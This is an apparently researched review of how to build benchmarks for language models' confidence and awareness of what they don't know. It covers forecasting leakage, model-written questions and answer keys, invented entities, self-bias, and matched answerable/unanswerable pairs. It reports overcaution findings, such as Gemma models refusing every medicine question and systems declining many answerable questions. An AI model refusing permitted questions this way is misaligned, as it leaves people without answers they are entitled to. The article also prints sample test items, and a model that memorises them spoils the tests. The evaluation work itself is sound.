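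Questions written from later news have a similar problem. One question in Daily Oracle is whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. A sensible forecaster would put the chance near zero and score badly, because the answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific in this way, although they call the judgement subjective.

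The weak classifiers that did well on yes-or-no questions from this dataset also got up to 80% of its multiple-choice questions right without seeing any news, more than any model in the table above. Writing similar questions with the opposite answer helps only partly. Writing the question from material published before the event and looking up the outcome afterwards is better.

Models can also copy human forecasts. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, cites a finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in how models compare with people, but the figure does suggest that the model added little of its own. Testers can hide the prices, though the model may have seen earlier ones in training. Paleka and colleagues suggest showing every model the market prices and measuring only how much its forecasts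 improve on them.

Leakage from the model's own memory is the hardest kind to prevent. Liptay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026, seemed to use later knowledge when forecasting from October 2025. Asai and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore what it knows is not enough, yet *Hindcast* (2026) relies on such an instruction for its forecasts without search.

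*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows why even a slight memory of the outcome matters. Suppose a model would forecast 40% without any such memory, and the event happens, giving a squared error of 0.36. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, reduces the error by three quarters, to 0.09. In general, moving the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the truth removes a share $w(2-w)$ of the squared error.

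Testers often look for such leakage by comparing scores before and after the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie made a similar comparison with questions that all resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so memory could not explain any difference. Four of five leading models still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions because their knowledge was fresher for those, which also contributes to Daily Oracle's gradual decline.

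One remedy is to compare questions that resolved just before and just after the cutoff, because knowledge should go stale gradually while memorised outcomes stop abruptly. This works poorly for a model such as Claude Opus 4.5, whose knowledge fades over several months. The other remedy is to compare the tested model with an older one that cannot have memorised any of the answers. If the tested model's Brier score worsens by 0.05 across its cutoff and the older model's worsens by 0.02 on the same questions, the remaining 0.03 is the estimated effect of leakage, provided both models' knowledge would otherwise have aged at the same rate.

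## Having a large model write the questions

News supplies a limited number of questions, and people have to check them. A large language model can cheaply write thousands more on almost any subject. But the tester no longer starts from a reported fact, so the answers need more careful checking.

### Where the answer key comes from

Model-written questions come from three procedures, each with its own kind of key.

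| What the generator works from | Source of the answer key | What can make the key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A supplied document | The document | The generator misreads it, the document is wrong or out of date, or the question has a second correct answer |
| Its own memory | Whatever the generator believes | The generator's own errors, which related models may share |
| An invented person, product or event | The tester's assumption that the subject does not exist | Something real has that name |

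Daily Oracle and LiveNewsBench both generate questions from news articles, so an auditor can check the answer key against the article without relying on the generating model's own knowledge.

When a model writes questions and answers from memory, the tester has no source to check the answers against. If the model gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the tester will mark "Canberra" wrong. A tester can still use such questions to collect facts that a model very likely knows, as Yang and colleagues did.

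The right response is the same for every invented subject, so such a test also needs questions about real things.

### From a Wikipedia page to a question

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, built one test from documents and another from invented names. The document test works as follows:

1. Start with 44,754 Wikipedia pages marked as good quality.
2. Sort them into ten groups by how central each page is in a network of links, which is a rough guide to how often its subject appears in training data. Draw 500 pages from each group.
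3. Pick one section of each page at random.
4. Have Llama-3.1-70B write a question that the section alone can answer.
5. In a separate step, have the same model answer the question from the section. Try again if the section does not contain the answer, and discard the question if the answer is longer than ten words.

This produces 5,000 questions. The researchers generate a new set for each evaluation, so the exact questions cannot have leaked into training data. Across three runs, the models' scores had an average standard deviation of about one percentage point or less.

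Human annotators checked 250 of the keys and found 97.2% correct. Of the other seven, they apparently could not verify five and found two partly correct. The annotators compared each key only with the Wikipedia section, so the check would catch a misreading of that section but not an error in Wikipedia or a fact that had changed since the researchers' September 2023 copy.

| Model | Declined to answer | Wrong when it answered | Correct overall |
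|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.7% |

Bang and colleagues count every refusal here as a false refusal, because the models had almost certainly trained on Wikipedia. That is too strict for a test of confidence. GPT-4o answered nearly every question and got almost half of its answers wrong, so the models evidently could not recall many of these facts. A model has probably read a fact that comes from Wikipedia, but the tester still has to question it repeatedly to find out whether it can recall the fact.

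### Names for things that do not exist

For the second test, the researchers invented names in two ways. In the first, they recombined words from real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines into names such as "Penapis lusitanica". They made 2,000 names of each kind and checked them against the databases that had supplied the words, one of species and one of about 250,000 medicines.

The other way was to have language models invent businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. Three models took turns, with two proposing names and the third combining them. The researchers searched for each name with a web search service and kept only those it did not find. Three rounds produced 1,950 names.

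They then asked the tested models about each name with ordinary requests such as "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?" Llama-3.1-70B judged whether each reply treated the subject as real, and it agreed with human judges on 94.8% of 440 replies. The table shows how often five of the 13 models treated the subject as real.

| Model | Recombined names treated as real | Model-invented names treated as real |
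|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.9% | 14.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.7% | 78.0% |

All five models did worse on the recombined names, probably because the parts are real. A model that recognises a genus may treat an invented species in it as real. The subject also made a large difference. GPT-4o treated 22% of the invented medicines as real but 91% of the invented bacteria.

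Two Gemma models scored perfectly on medicines because they refused to discuss any medicine, real or not. They were following a rule about medical advice, so their scores don't measure whether they noticed that the names were invented. A few questions about real medicines would have shown that the models refused those too.

The yes-or-no judgement also loses information. A Claude model described an invented plant as a flowering species native to Mexico, then added that this was about all it could confidently provide. This reply counts as a failure, just as a page of invented detail would. A numerical confidence score would have distinguished the two replies.

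### When an invented name turns out to be real

No search can prove that a name is unused. A species may be missing from the database, and a small shop may have no website. Someone may also open a business under the name after the tester checks it.

Bang and colleagues exclude any name they find in the search results. If a real name slips through, a model that correctly describes its owner appears to be inventing things. Suppose 20 of 1,000 supposedly invented names are real, and a well-informed model describes those 20 correctly with 95% confidence and gives 1% confidence to its answers about the other 980. Its average confidence is 2.9%, and about two thirds of that comes from the 20 real names.

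To fix this, the tester should delete the question for every model and recalculate all the scores. The question should not be moved to the known facts, because it has no sourced answer. If a model's confident reply led to the discovery, the tester should also search again for a random sample of the other names, as with surprising correct answers about the news.

Publishing an invented name also exposes it to search engines and later training data, so each round needs new names.

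### Real and invented questions side by side

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced UnknownBench in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*. The three-part benchmark contains unanswerable questions alongside answerable ones of the same type.

| Part | Unanswerable example | Answerable example | Number of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concepts | What is the capital city of Eprurg? | What is the capital city of France? | 2,078 and 2,072 |
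| False premises | Name a reason why human blood is colorless? | Name a reason why human blood is red? | 2,365 and 2,365 |
| Altered natural questions | What is the orange stuff on my Wazzasoft? | What is the orange stuff on my sushi? | 2,173 and 2,266 |

The researchers made the invented-concept questions without a language model. They put names from an online fantasy name generator into question templates that people had written. For the third part, software replaced a random noun in a real question with an invented word.

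Unlike the other two parts, the false premises test whether a model applies facts it probably has, rather than whether it notices a gap in its knowledge. To reject the idea that human blood is colourless, for example, a model has to know that blood is red.

The best model tested, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, declined 65.1% of the unanswerable questions and 12.1% of the answerable ones. The base version of Llama-2-7B declined the two kinds at nearly the same rate, 7.4% and 7.1%. In a separate prompt, the researchers also asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 without answering. Most models gave higher ratings to the answerable questions.

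Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) used UnknownBench in *Stick to What You Know*. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on example responses after removing claims that the model could not consistently recall. On the invented concepts, it declined 66.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on the unedited responses. But it also wrongly refused more of the answerable questions, about 27% compared with 12%, calculated from the reported precision and recall. Most of the apparent gain in recognising invented things therefore came with a greater general tendency to refuse.

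### Inventing a whole world

A single invented name supports only a few questions. Some researchers have instead invented sets of connected facts, which lets them control exactly what a model has seen.

In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) did this with events set between 2030 and 2035. They took the structure of real elections, tournaments and disasters from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts, and had language models fill it with new events. The result covers 24,530 people, places and other entities. They checked them all and edited about 35% by hand so that, for example, a typhoon's severity matches its wind speed and no two disasters strike the same place at the same time.

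They compared ways of teaching models new facts and did not measure confidence, but the same material would suit a confidence test. A tester could train a model on half of the facts and then ask about all of them. If the model can tell what it has learned, its confidence should be higher on the half it was trained on.

One of their results shows why such a test would be useful. Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 72.5% of questions and had an average accuracy of only 17.1% with several methods that look up relevant facts and add them to the prompt. It often abstained even when the prompt contained the relevant facts, so it may have been reacting to the subject or to a date in the future.

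Zheng and colleagues kept already settled facts in their invented futures, such as the venues of scheduled tournaments, and a model may know these from ordinary training. From 2030 onwards, real events will also start to contradict the invented ones.

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) avoids this by inventing a company's private records. Its test, RIKER, first fills a database with tenants, landlords, rents and employees. Templates then turn the database into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, so no language model writes the documents. The database is the answer key, and changing the random seed produces a new set of records.

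The tested model reads the documents and answers questions about them. About a tenth of the questions have no answer in the documents, so any specific answer the model gives is made up. These questions are about people who appear in none of the documents or details that a document leaves out, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause.

With about 32,000 tokens of documents, GLM-4.5 invented no answers. Qwen3-Coder-30B answered 79.3% of the questions about single documents correctly, but it invented answers to 68.2% of the unanswerable ones. A model can evidently be good at finding facts and still fail to detect when they are missing.

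Some of the other differences rest on very few questions. Qwen3-Next-80B's rate of inventing answers fell from 40.9% to 9.6% when the documents became four times longer, but the scores imply only about 11 distinct unanswerable questions at the shorter length, each asked eight times. The drop may reflect a different and larger set of questions more than any real improvement.

RIKER also tests whether a model detects when information is missing from documents it is given. Detecting gaps in its own memory is a different task, since the model cannot reread its training data.

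### Valid questions can still be too easy

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) compared model-written questions with human-written ones. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two demanding reading tests, CondaQA and DROP. CondaQA tests reasoning about what follows from a negated statement, and DROP requires counting, comparison or arithmetic with the numbers in a passage.

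The instructions given to human writers worked poorly as prompts. The researchers ended up generating several questions for each passage and keeping the first that passed a series of automatic checks. One researcher then judged a larger sample of about 100 questions for each test and found that 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions met the original guidelines.

The researchers also had the model make small edits to passages or questions to see whether a tested model would still answer correctly. Language-processing researchers generally preferred these edits to the human ones, but the model's edits were easier for the tested models. Manual checks alone would not have revealed this. The tested models also ranked differently on the two sets of edits, especially when a model had to answer every variant of a passage correctly to score.

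The difference for DROP may be partly because the original's human writers had to produce questions that an existing model could not answer, while Gill and colleagues set no such condition.

Easy questions weaken confidence tests because they leave few wrong answers. If a model gets 490 of 500 questions right, its AUROC depends heavily on its confidence in the ten wrong answers. A tester who adds harder questions should choose them by some feature of the source, such as how obscure the page is, because keeping only the questions the tested model fails would distort its measured calibration.

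### Tests that favour the model that wrote them

A model may also do better on its own questions than on anyone else's. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured this *self-bias* with seven models that each wrote a mathematics test and a language-understanding test. Since tests differ in difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. Self-bias is the difference between this ratio on the model's own test and on a human-written one:

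$$\mathcal{B}=\frac{R_{\text{own}}}{\bar{R}_{\text{own}}}-\frac{R_{\text{human}}}{\bar{R}_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $R$ is the model's score and $\bar{R}$ is the reference average. Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test, where the average is 60%, and 50% on the human test, where the average is also 50%. Its self-bias is 1.10 − 1.00, or 0.10. The seven models had an average self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

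To find the cause, the researchers varied one part of the test at a time.

| What the model supplied | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Answer keys for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions, with wording and keys from another model | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| New wording for human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong answer keys caused most of the problems. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, so its wrong answer is marked correct.

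Errors shared by the answer key and the tested model can completely hide the model's overconfidence. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 80 are correct. If ten of its 20 wrong answers match wrong answers in the key, the tester records 90% accuracy and perfect calibration. An unrelated model that answers those ten questions correctly is marked wrong on them, so it loses ten points of accuracy and looks overconfident.

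Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found self-bias in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language in several languages with little online material, such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three models translated them into English. The researchers ranked the three models' translations using either an independent scoring model or the model that had written the texts. The table shows how many places higher, on average, each model ranked on its own test than on its rivals' tests.

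| Model | Independent scoring | Scoring by the model that wrote the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

When a model both wrote the texts and scored the translations, it ranked itself first. For Claude Opus 4, most of the advantage came from the scoring. The texts also contributed, because each model used a narrow range of phrases that it could translate well. By the researchers' measure, 22.3% of Gemini's texts were badly repetitive.

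These studies measured accuracy or translation quality, not confidence, so they give only indirect evidence about confidence tests. Wrong answer keys are the most directly relevant problem, since they distort recorded accuracy. They should be a smaller problem when the answers come from documents than when a model solves its own mathematics problems. Style probably matters much less for short factual questions in English. Xu and colleagues report that models write more varied text in widely used languages, and wording had a small effect in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

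Invented names can also favour or handicap particular models. When a single model supplied all the names in HalluLens, Mistral-Nemo was fooled least often by the names it had written. But names from Llama-3.1-405B were harder than the others for both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B itself. Because writing the names does not always help a model, testers cannot correct for the effect by subtracting a fixed amount from its score.

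### Models agree about things that do not exist

Invented questions have a further weakness if they come with answer options. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), one model made up a concept, wrote a multiple-choice question about it and marked one option as correct. Other models then tried to answer. The models agreed on the answers to a surprising extent, even though no fact made any option right. The same happened with questions about invented short stories.

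Suppose a generator invents the "Halvorsen damping law" and offers four descriptions, one about vibrations in bridges and the others about bird migration, tax revenue and the ageing of wine. The word "damping" is enough to suggest bridges. Most hints are less obvious, but models trained on similar text will tend to find the same option plausible, and the generator probably marked that option as correct because it found it plausible too.

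Such a question looks answerable to a model related to the one that wrote it. One option stands out, so the model may assign it a high probability, and that option matches the answer key. The tester then records a confident, correct answer about something that does not exist. Good calibration on these questions would only show that the model can predict what another model would write.

Agreement between models is also poor evidence that a fact is real. If testers validate generated questions by keeping those that several models answer alike, they could keep the made-up facts that models are most likely to produce. For invented subjects, it is safer to ask open questions and count every specific answer as wrong.

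### Rankings are more reliable than scores

Some evidence favours model-written tests. *YourBench* (2025), a tool that writes questions from documents, reproduced the ranking of models on seven parts of the MMLU exam for less than $15 in total. Yuan and colleagues had several models write tests, reword one another's questions and correct one another's answer keys. They then combined the tests, giving more weight to those that agreed best with the combined result. This raised the average correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833.

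*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about search engines. Systems generally scored higher on model-written queries than on human ones, and GPT-4 rated their results higher than people did. The system rankings still agreed moderately to strongly with those from human queries and judgements. The study used only one collection, with 51 human and 31 model-written queries.

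Generated questions can rank models correctly but still mismeasure their calibration. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on a human-written test and 70%, 80% and 90% on a generated one. The ranking is the same, but if each model's stated confidence on both tests equals its score on the human-written one, all three look calibrated on that test and underconfident by ten points on the generated one. Testers can therefore rely on generated questions more for ranking models than for measuring the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

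### Choosing generators and auditing the keys

The simplest protection against self-bias is to use several generators and test none of them. HalluLens used three generators for its invented names but also tested all three. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3 Sonnet as a generator, the ranking of the three models they compared stayed the same. This is reassuring, but three models is a small sample.

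If a test covers all the leading models, there may be no leading model left to write the questions without also being tested on them. For questions from documents, an older model may be good enough, as Llama-3.1-70B's 97.2% suggests. Otherwise, the tester can record which model wrote each question and score each model only on questions written by other developers' models. The models are then scored on slightly different sets, so the tester should also compare them on the questions they share.

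Answer keys should come from documents whenever a question has a real answer. People should check a random sample of the keys against the source document and, ideally, a second source. They should also look for ambiguous wording and for correct answers missing from the key.

The error rate in a sample is only an estimate of the rate in the whole set. Suppose a tester generates 2,000 questions, checks 200 at random and finds six wrong keys. The sample's error rate is 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%, or 28 to 128 wrong keys among the 2,000. Smaller samples are much less informative. Gill and colleagues' final prompt for DROP produced 16 valid questions out of 16, which is compatible with an error rate as high as 17%. The larger sample had an error rate of 11.3%.

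The error rate in the answer keys also limits how small a calibration gap the test can detect. A model that states 90% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 900 right is perfectly calibrated. If 3% of the answer keys are wrong at random, the tester marks about 27 of the correct answers as errors. Recorded accuracy falls to 87.3%, and the model looks overconfident by 2.7 points.

The distortion matters most at high confidence. If a model gives 200 answers with 99% confidence and 198 are right, the same error rate in the answer key adds about six false errors to the two real ones, so the key accounts for three quarters of the model's apparent mistakes. Correcting only the keys that contradict the model's confident answers would bias the result in its favour, so the tester should either recheck every key or report the audited error rate beside the calibration score.

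## Pairing answerable with unanswerable questions and removing wording cues

A model that declines every question gets the best possible score on a test made up only of unanswerable ones. *MARO* (2026) compares systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports. In each run, one system declined all ten questions that could not be answered from the reports, which would be a perfect score on a test of only those questions, but it also declined 18 or 19 of the 90 that could be answered.

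Adding answerable questions helps only if the score takes them into account. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of datasets that mixes the two kinds, measures *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions a model declines, and *precision*, the share of its refusals that were justified. The researchers focus on recall because most models they tested had high precision, but recall alone favours a model that always abstains. F1, which combines the two measures, is also lenient towards such a model. If a share $u$ of the questions is unanswerable, a model that always abstains has a recall of 1 and a precision of $u$, so its F1 is $2u/(1+u)$. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used a version of the collection in which 44.7% of the questions are unanswerable, so a model that declined every question would have an F1 of 0.62 out of 1.

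*Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses stricter scores. One is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on the two kinds of question:

$$\text{HM}=\frac{2\,A_{\text{ans}}\,A_{\text{unans}}}{A_{\text{ans}}+A_{\text{unans}}}$$

Dual accuracy gives credit for a matched pair only if the model answers the answerable question correctly and declines the unanswerable one, so a model that always abstains scores zero. To test confidence, a tester can calculate the share of pairs in which the model is more confident on the answerable question, counting ties as half. A model whose confidence never varies then scores 50%.

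### When the two halves look different

A mixed test can still fail if its answerable and unanswerable questions look different, because a model can then sort them by a *wording cue*, a feature of a question's text, such as a date, that hints whether the model can know the answer. SelfAware, the test of unanswerable questions by Yin and colleagues, has this problem. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, point out that it labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable however much the respondent knows about mountains.

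Two studies measured how well a question's wording reveals whether it is answerable. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (*Knowing When Not to Answer*, 2026) trained a simple classifier to separate answerable from unanswerable questions by the words they contain, ignoring word order. Wagner (*Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, 2026) did the same for CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false assumption.

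| Test set | How the two halves differ | AUROC from the text alone |
|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | Different sources | 0.94 |
| KUQ | Different sources | 0.94 |
| CREPE | Same forum, sound or false assumption | 0.59 |
| MuSiQue | Same question, one supporting passage replaced | 0.48 |
| SUM | Small edit to a mathematics problem | 0.24 |

A classifier trained on either SelfAware or KUQ also worked on the other, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91. A model that does well on both has therefore not passed two independent tests.

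Wagner also asked models directly whether they could answer each question correctly. Gemma 2 2B's replies separated SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC on CREPE was only 0.66. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 0.81 to 0.63. Some of the drop may be because a false assumption is harder to notice than a philosophical question. But on SelfAware, the classifier did about as well using only the words (0.87 in Wagner's version), so neither model's score there is good evidence of self-knowledge.

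### A test on two days of news

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, published in October 2026, applied a mixed test to commercial products. The test had 400 multiple-choice questions, half on facts from news articles dated 17 or 18 November 2025 and half on general knowledge. GPT-4o-mini wrote both halves. For a news question, it reworded one fact from an article, picked a keyword as the answer, and wrote the question and three wrong options. For a general question, its only input was a theme of one or two words from an article. Every question had a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer".

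The researchers asked five products each question twice, once with web search available and once without it. Without search, the products abstained on at most 0.5% of the general questions and got 98.5% to 99.5% of them right. The table shows their results on the news questions.

| Product, without search | Abstained | Questions answered | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 77% | 47 | 79% |
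| Grok 4 Fast | 70% | 60 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 82 | 77% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 101 | 72% |
| Mistral Small | 43% | 113 | 69% |

Random guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time, so the products could evidently work out many of the answers. One question asks which precious metal had fallen to 1,25,800 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi, a price that suggests gold. Another asks when Monster Beverage's share price reached its highest point in the past year, and the correct option is the latest of the four dates.

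The products that abstained more were also more accurate when they answered. They may have skipped the questions they were least likely to guess correctly, which would be a useful form of self-knowledge. But the differences are small given how few answers there were, and the researchers didn't make the products guess on the questions they skipped, so we can't tell whether those questions were harder for them.

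### What the time cues explain

After the test, the researchers searched the questions for time cues, meaning a year from 2024 to 2029 or words such as "November", "recent", "latest" and "today". Such cues appeared in 117 of the 200 news questions (58%) but in only one general question. The generator's instructions had made this likely, because they called for a day, month or year in any time-sensitive news fact and banned time-sensitive information from the general questions.

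A program that abstained whenever it found one of these cues would therefore have abstained on 58% of the news questions and 0.5% of the general ones. Both figures are within the range of the products' abstention rates. The researchers break down searches by cue, but not abstentions, so it is unknown how much the products' abstentions depended on the cues.

For searches, the effect is clear.

| Product, with search | Searched, general questions | Searched, news without a time cue | Searched, news with a time cue |
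|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 82% | 98% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 77% | 99% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 2% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 66% | 62% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast still searched for most news questions without a cue, so the listed words cannot explain all of their behaviour. Other wording might have prompted some searches. For example, "the second Trump administration" places a question in time without naming a year, so the list would miss it. The general questions were also very easy, so the products may have searched for the news questions because they were obscure rather than recent.

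Mistral Small rarely searched, but it was right 38 of the 39 times it did. It abstained on 90 of the 152 news questions for which it did not search. It may have detected that it lacked the answer without using the tool that could supply it.

### Which results survive the study's faults

The researchers report serious faults. Some answer keys are wrong or are correct for only one day, and some questions refer to an article the product cannot access. GPT-5 mini never received the shared instructions, which included a sentence discouraging needless searches, while Grok 4 Fast received a stray sentence about invoice data. The program recorded a search for every Gemini response, whether or not one had occurred. Claude's search record is unverified. In 31 of the 79 cases where Claude apparently searched and then abstained, its stated reason mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date, which suggests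 that the search results never reached the final answer.

Most of these problems don't undermine the gap in abstention without search. A wrong answer key changes whether an answer counts as correct, but not whether the product abstained. Unclear questions could explain some abstentions, though probably not 43% to 77%. The inconsistent prompts make comparisons between products unreliable, but each product had the same prompt for both kinds of question. The effect of time cues on GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast still holds for the same reason.

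The results for Gemini with search are no longer available, and the accuracy figures are rough. The products are more than a year old, so their exact rates are weak evidence about current models. The lasting lesson is that the design leaves the cause of the gap in abstention unclear, since it could be recency, obscurity, wording or any mixture of them.

### Matching the two halves

In a better test, the answerable and unanswerable questions differ only in whether the model could have learned the answer. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) does this for reading questions with 800 pairs, each with one answerable and one unanswerable question about the same paragraph. It takes at most three pairs from any Wikipedia article, so no single subject dominates. A test of memory doesn't give the model a paragraph, but it can draw its answerable questions from older news.

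1. Pick a kind of event that recurs, such as an appointment, a court ruling or a cup final. Take one recent case from after the safety margin and one from well before the model's measured cutoff.
2. Match the country, the type and fame of the people or organisations involved, and the amount of press coverage. Use the same time of year where possible, since some news is seasonal.
3. Write both questions from one template, with the same generator and instructions. Match their length, date format and type of answer.
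4. Apply the same checks to both, and if one question fails, remove the pair.
5. Keep the older questions that the model gets wrong.

Models may treat a subject's fame as a sign that they know the answer. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), GPT-4o's stated confidence had a correlation of 0.31 with how famous the subject was, but only 0.21 with whether the model had known the fact. For a Claude model, the two correlations were almost equal. If the older questions involve presidents and the recent ones involve deputy ministers, GPT-4o's confidence could fall because deputy ministers are less famous.

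The last step supplies the obscure older questions that Kazei added to distinguish ignorance from a reaction to the year. A model that recognises its own ignorance should have low confidence on these questions too.

The match cannot be perfect, because the older event will usually have had more coverage. Choosing an event from shortly before the cutoff reduces this difference, but the model may then know too little about the event.

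### One pair, with and without dates

A question about the 2025 vote for Ukraine's prime minister pairs naturally with one about the March 2020 vote. Only the 2025 vote took place after Gemini 3 Pro's training cutoff.

| Version | Older event | Recent event |
|---|---|---|
| With dates | Who succeeded Oleksiy Honcharuk as prime minister of Ukraine on 4 March 2020? | Who succeeded Denys Shmyhal as prime minister of Ukraine on 17 July 2025? |
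| Without dates | Who succeeded Oleksiy Honcharuk as prime minister of Ukraine? | Who succeeded Denys Shmyhal as prime minister of Ukraine? |
| Stored answer | Denys Shmyhal | Yulia Svyrydenko |

The recent question contains the answer to the older one, so the tester must ask them in separate conversations.

Suppose that over many such pairs, a model's average confidence is 90% on older events and 20% on recent ones when the questions have dates. Without dates, the averages are 88% and 60%. The gap shrinks from 70 points to 28, so 42 points depended on the dates. The remaining 28 points could reflect missing knowledge or other differences between the halves of each pair. The tester can also date only the recent questions to recreate the imbalance in the test on two days of news and measure how much it inflates the gap.

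Removing a date can make a question ambiguous. Without its date, "Whom did Ukraine's parliament confirm as prime minister on 17 July 2025?" has many correct answers, so low confidence would be reasonable even for a model that knows them all. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) found that removing time references from questions reduced accuracy by 40% to 48%, and gave ambiguity as one likely cause. Naming the previous prime minister in the question avoids this ambiguity. For other events, the tester may need to add a different detail or leave the pair out of the undated version.

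The system prompt can contain a date too. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that some system-prompt dates made the small model Llama-3.2-3B refuse questions, with replies such as "the date you've given me is in the past". Plausible dates caused almost no loss of accuracy but still changed individual answers. Testers should therefore use the same system-prompt date for every version of a pair and report it.

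### Checking the wording with a simple classifier

Even careful matching can leave unnoticed cues, so the tester should check whether a program without the answers can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The method comes from research on *membership inference*, the task of determining whether a text was in a model's training data. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined a dataset of Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and after the start of 2023. A classifier that used only the words on the pages identified 94.7% of the older pages while mislabelling 5% of the newer ones. At the same error rate, the best published method, which examined the language model, identified 43.2%.

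For paired questions, the check works as follows:

1. Label each question "older" or "recent", and remove the answers.
2. Train a word-counting classifier on 80% of the pairs.
3. Have it predict the labels of the other 20%.
4. Repeat with different splits until it has predicted every question once, then calculate the AUROC.

Both questions in a pair must stay on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise, the classifier can learn in training that one question is "older" and then give its near-identical partner in the test set the same, wrong label. This probably explains the AUROC of 0.24 for SUM, which is well below chance.

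A result near 0.5 is good, though with 100 pairs, chance alone can move it by about 0.08 in either direction. Kazei ran a similar check on the questions used to study refusals in small models. Classifiers given only the question text predicted whether an event was from before or after the cutoff with 94% to 95% accuracy, because nearly every question about a later event named a year.

Removing the years will not always be enough. Das and colleagues found that scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a file name from a conference with a March deadline. *Leak It* (2026) examined texts split at random, with no difference in date. Looking for dates worked little better than chance on these texts (0.556), but a word-counting classifier still reached 0.646.

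If the classifier succeeds, the tester can look at which words it relied on, rewrite those questions and run the check again on new pairs. Rewriting until one classifier fails is weak evidence that the cues are gone, because another classifier may find different ones. A classifier that only counts words cannot recognise that an unfamiliar company is probably new, so a low score does not rule out subtler cues.

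A classifier given only the text of a question can also predict whether the tested model will answer correctly, which shows how much of a confidence score could come from the question alone. Seo and colleagues used a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, too small to store many of the facts, to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets.

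The researchers subtracted this score from that of a probe reading Llama's own activations. On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, the probe scored 0.89 and the text encoder 0.83, a difference of 0.06. On subject areas missing from the training questions, the scores fell to 0.70 and 0.58, but the difference doubled to about 0.13. This harder test therefore gave better evidence of self-knowledge, despite the probe's lower score. The subtraction is only approximate, and a stronger text classifier might reduce the difference.

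### Checking whether confidence is specific to the model

Even if the wording contains no cues, a model's confidence may reflect how hard a question is for models in general. Earlier two-model comparisons found only a small advantage for a model's own signals. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), 20 models each judged once whether they could answer a question. The researchers then asked one representative model per benchmark for the same judgement 20 more times. The average judgement of all the models predicted that model's success better than its own repeated judgements in every case but one, where the two were nearly equal.

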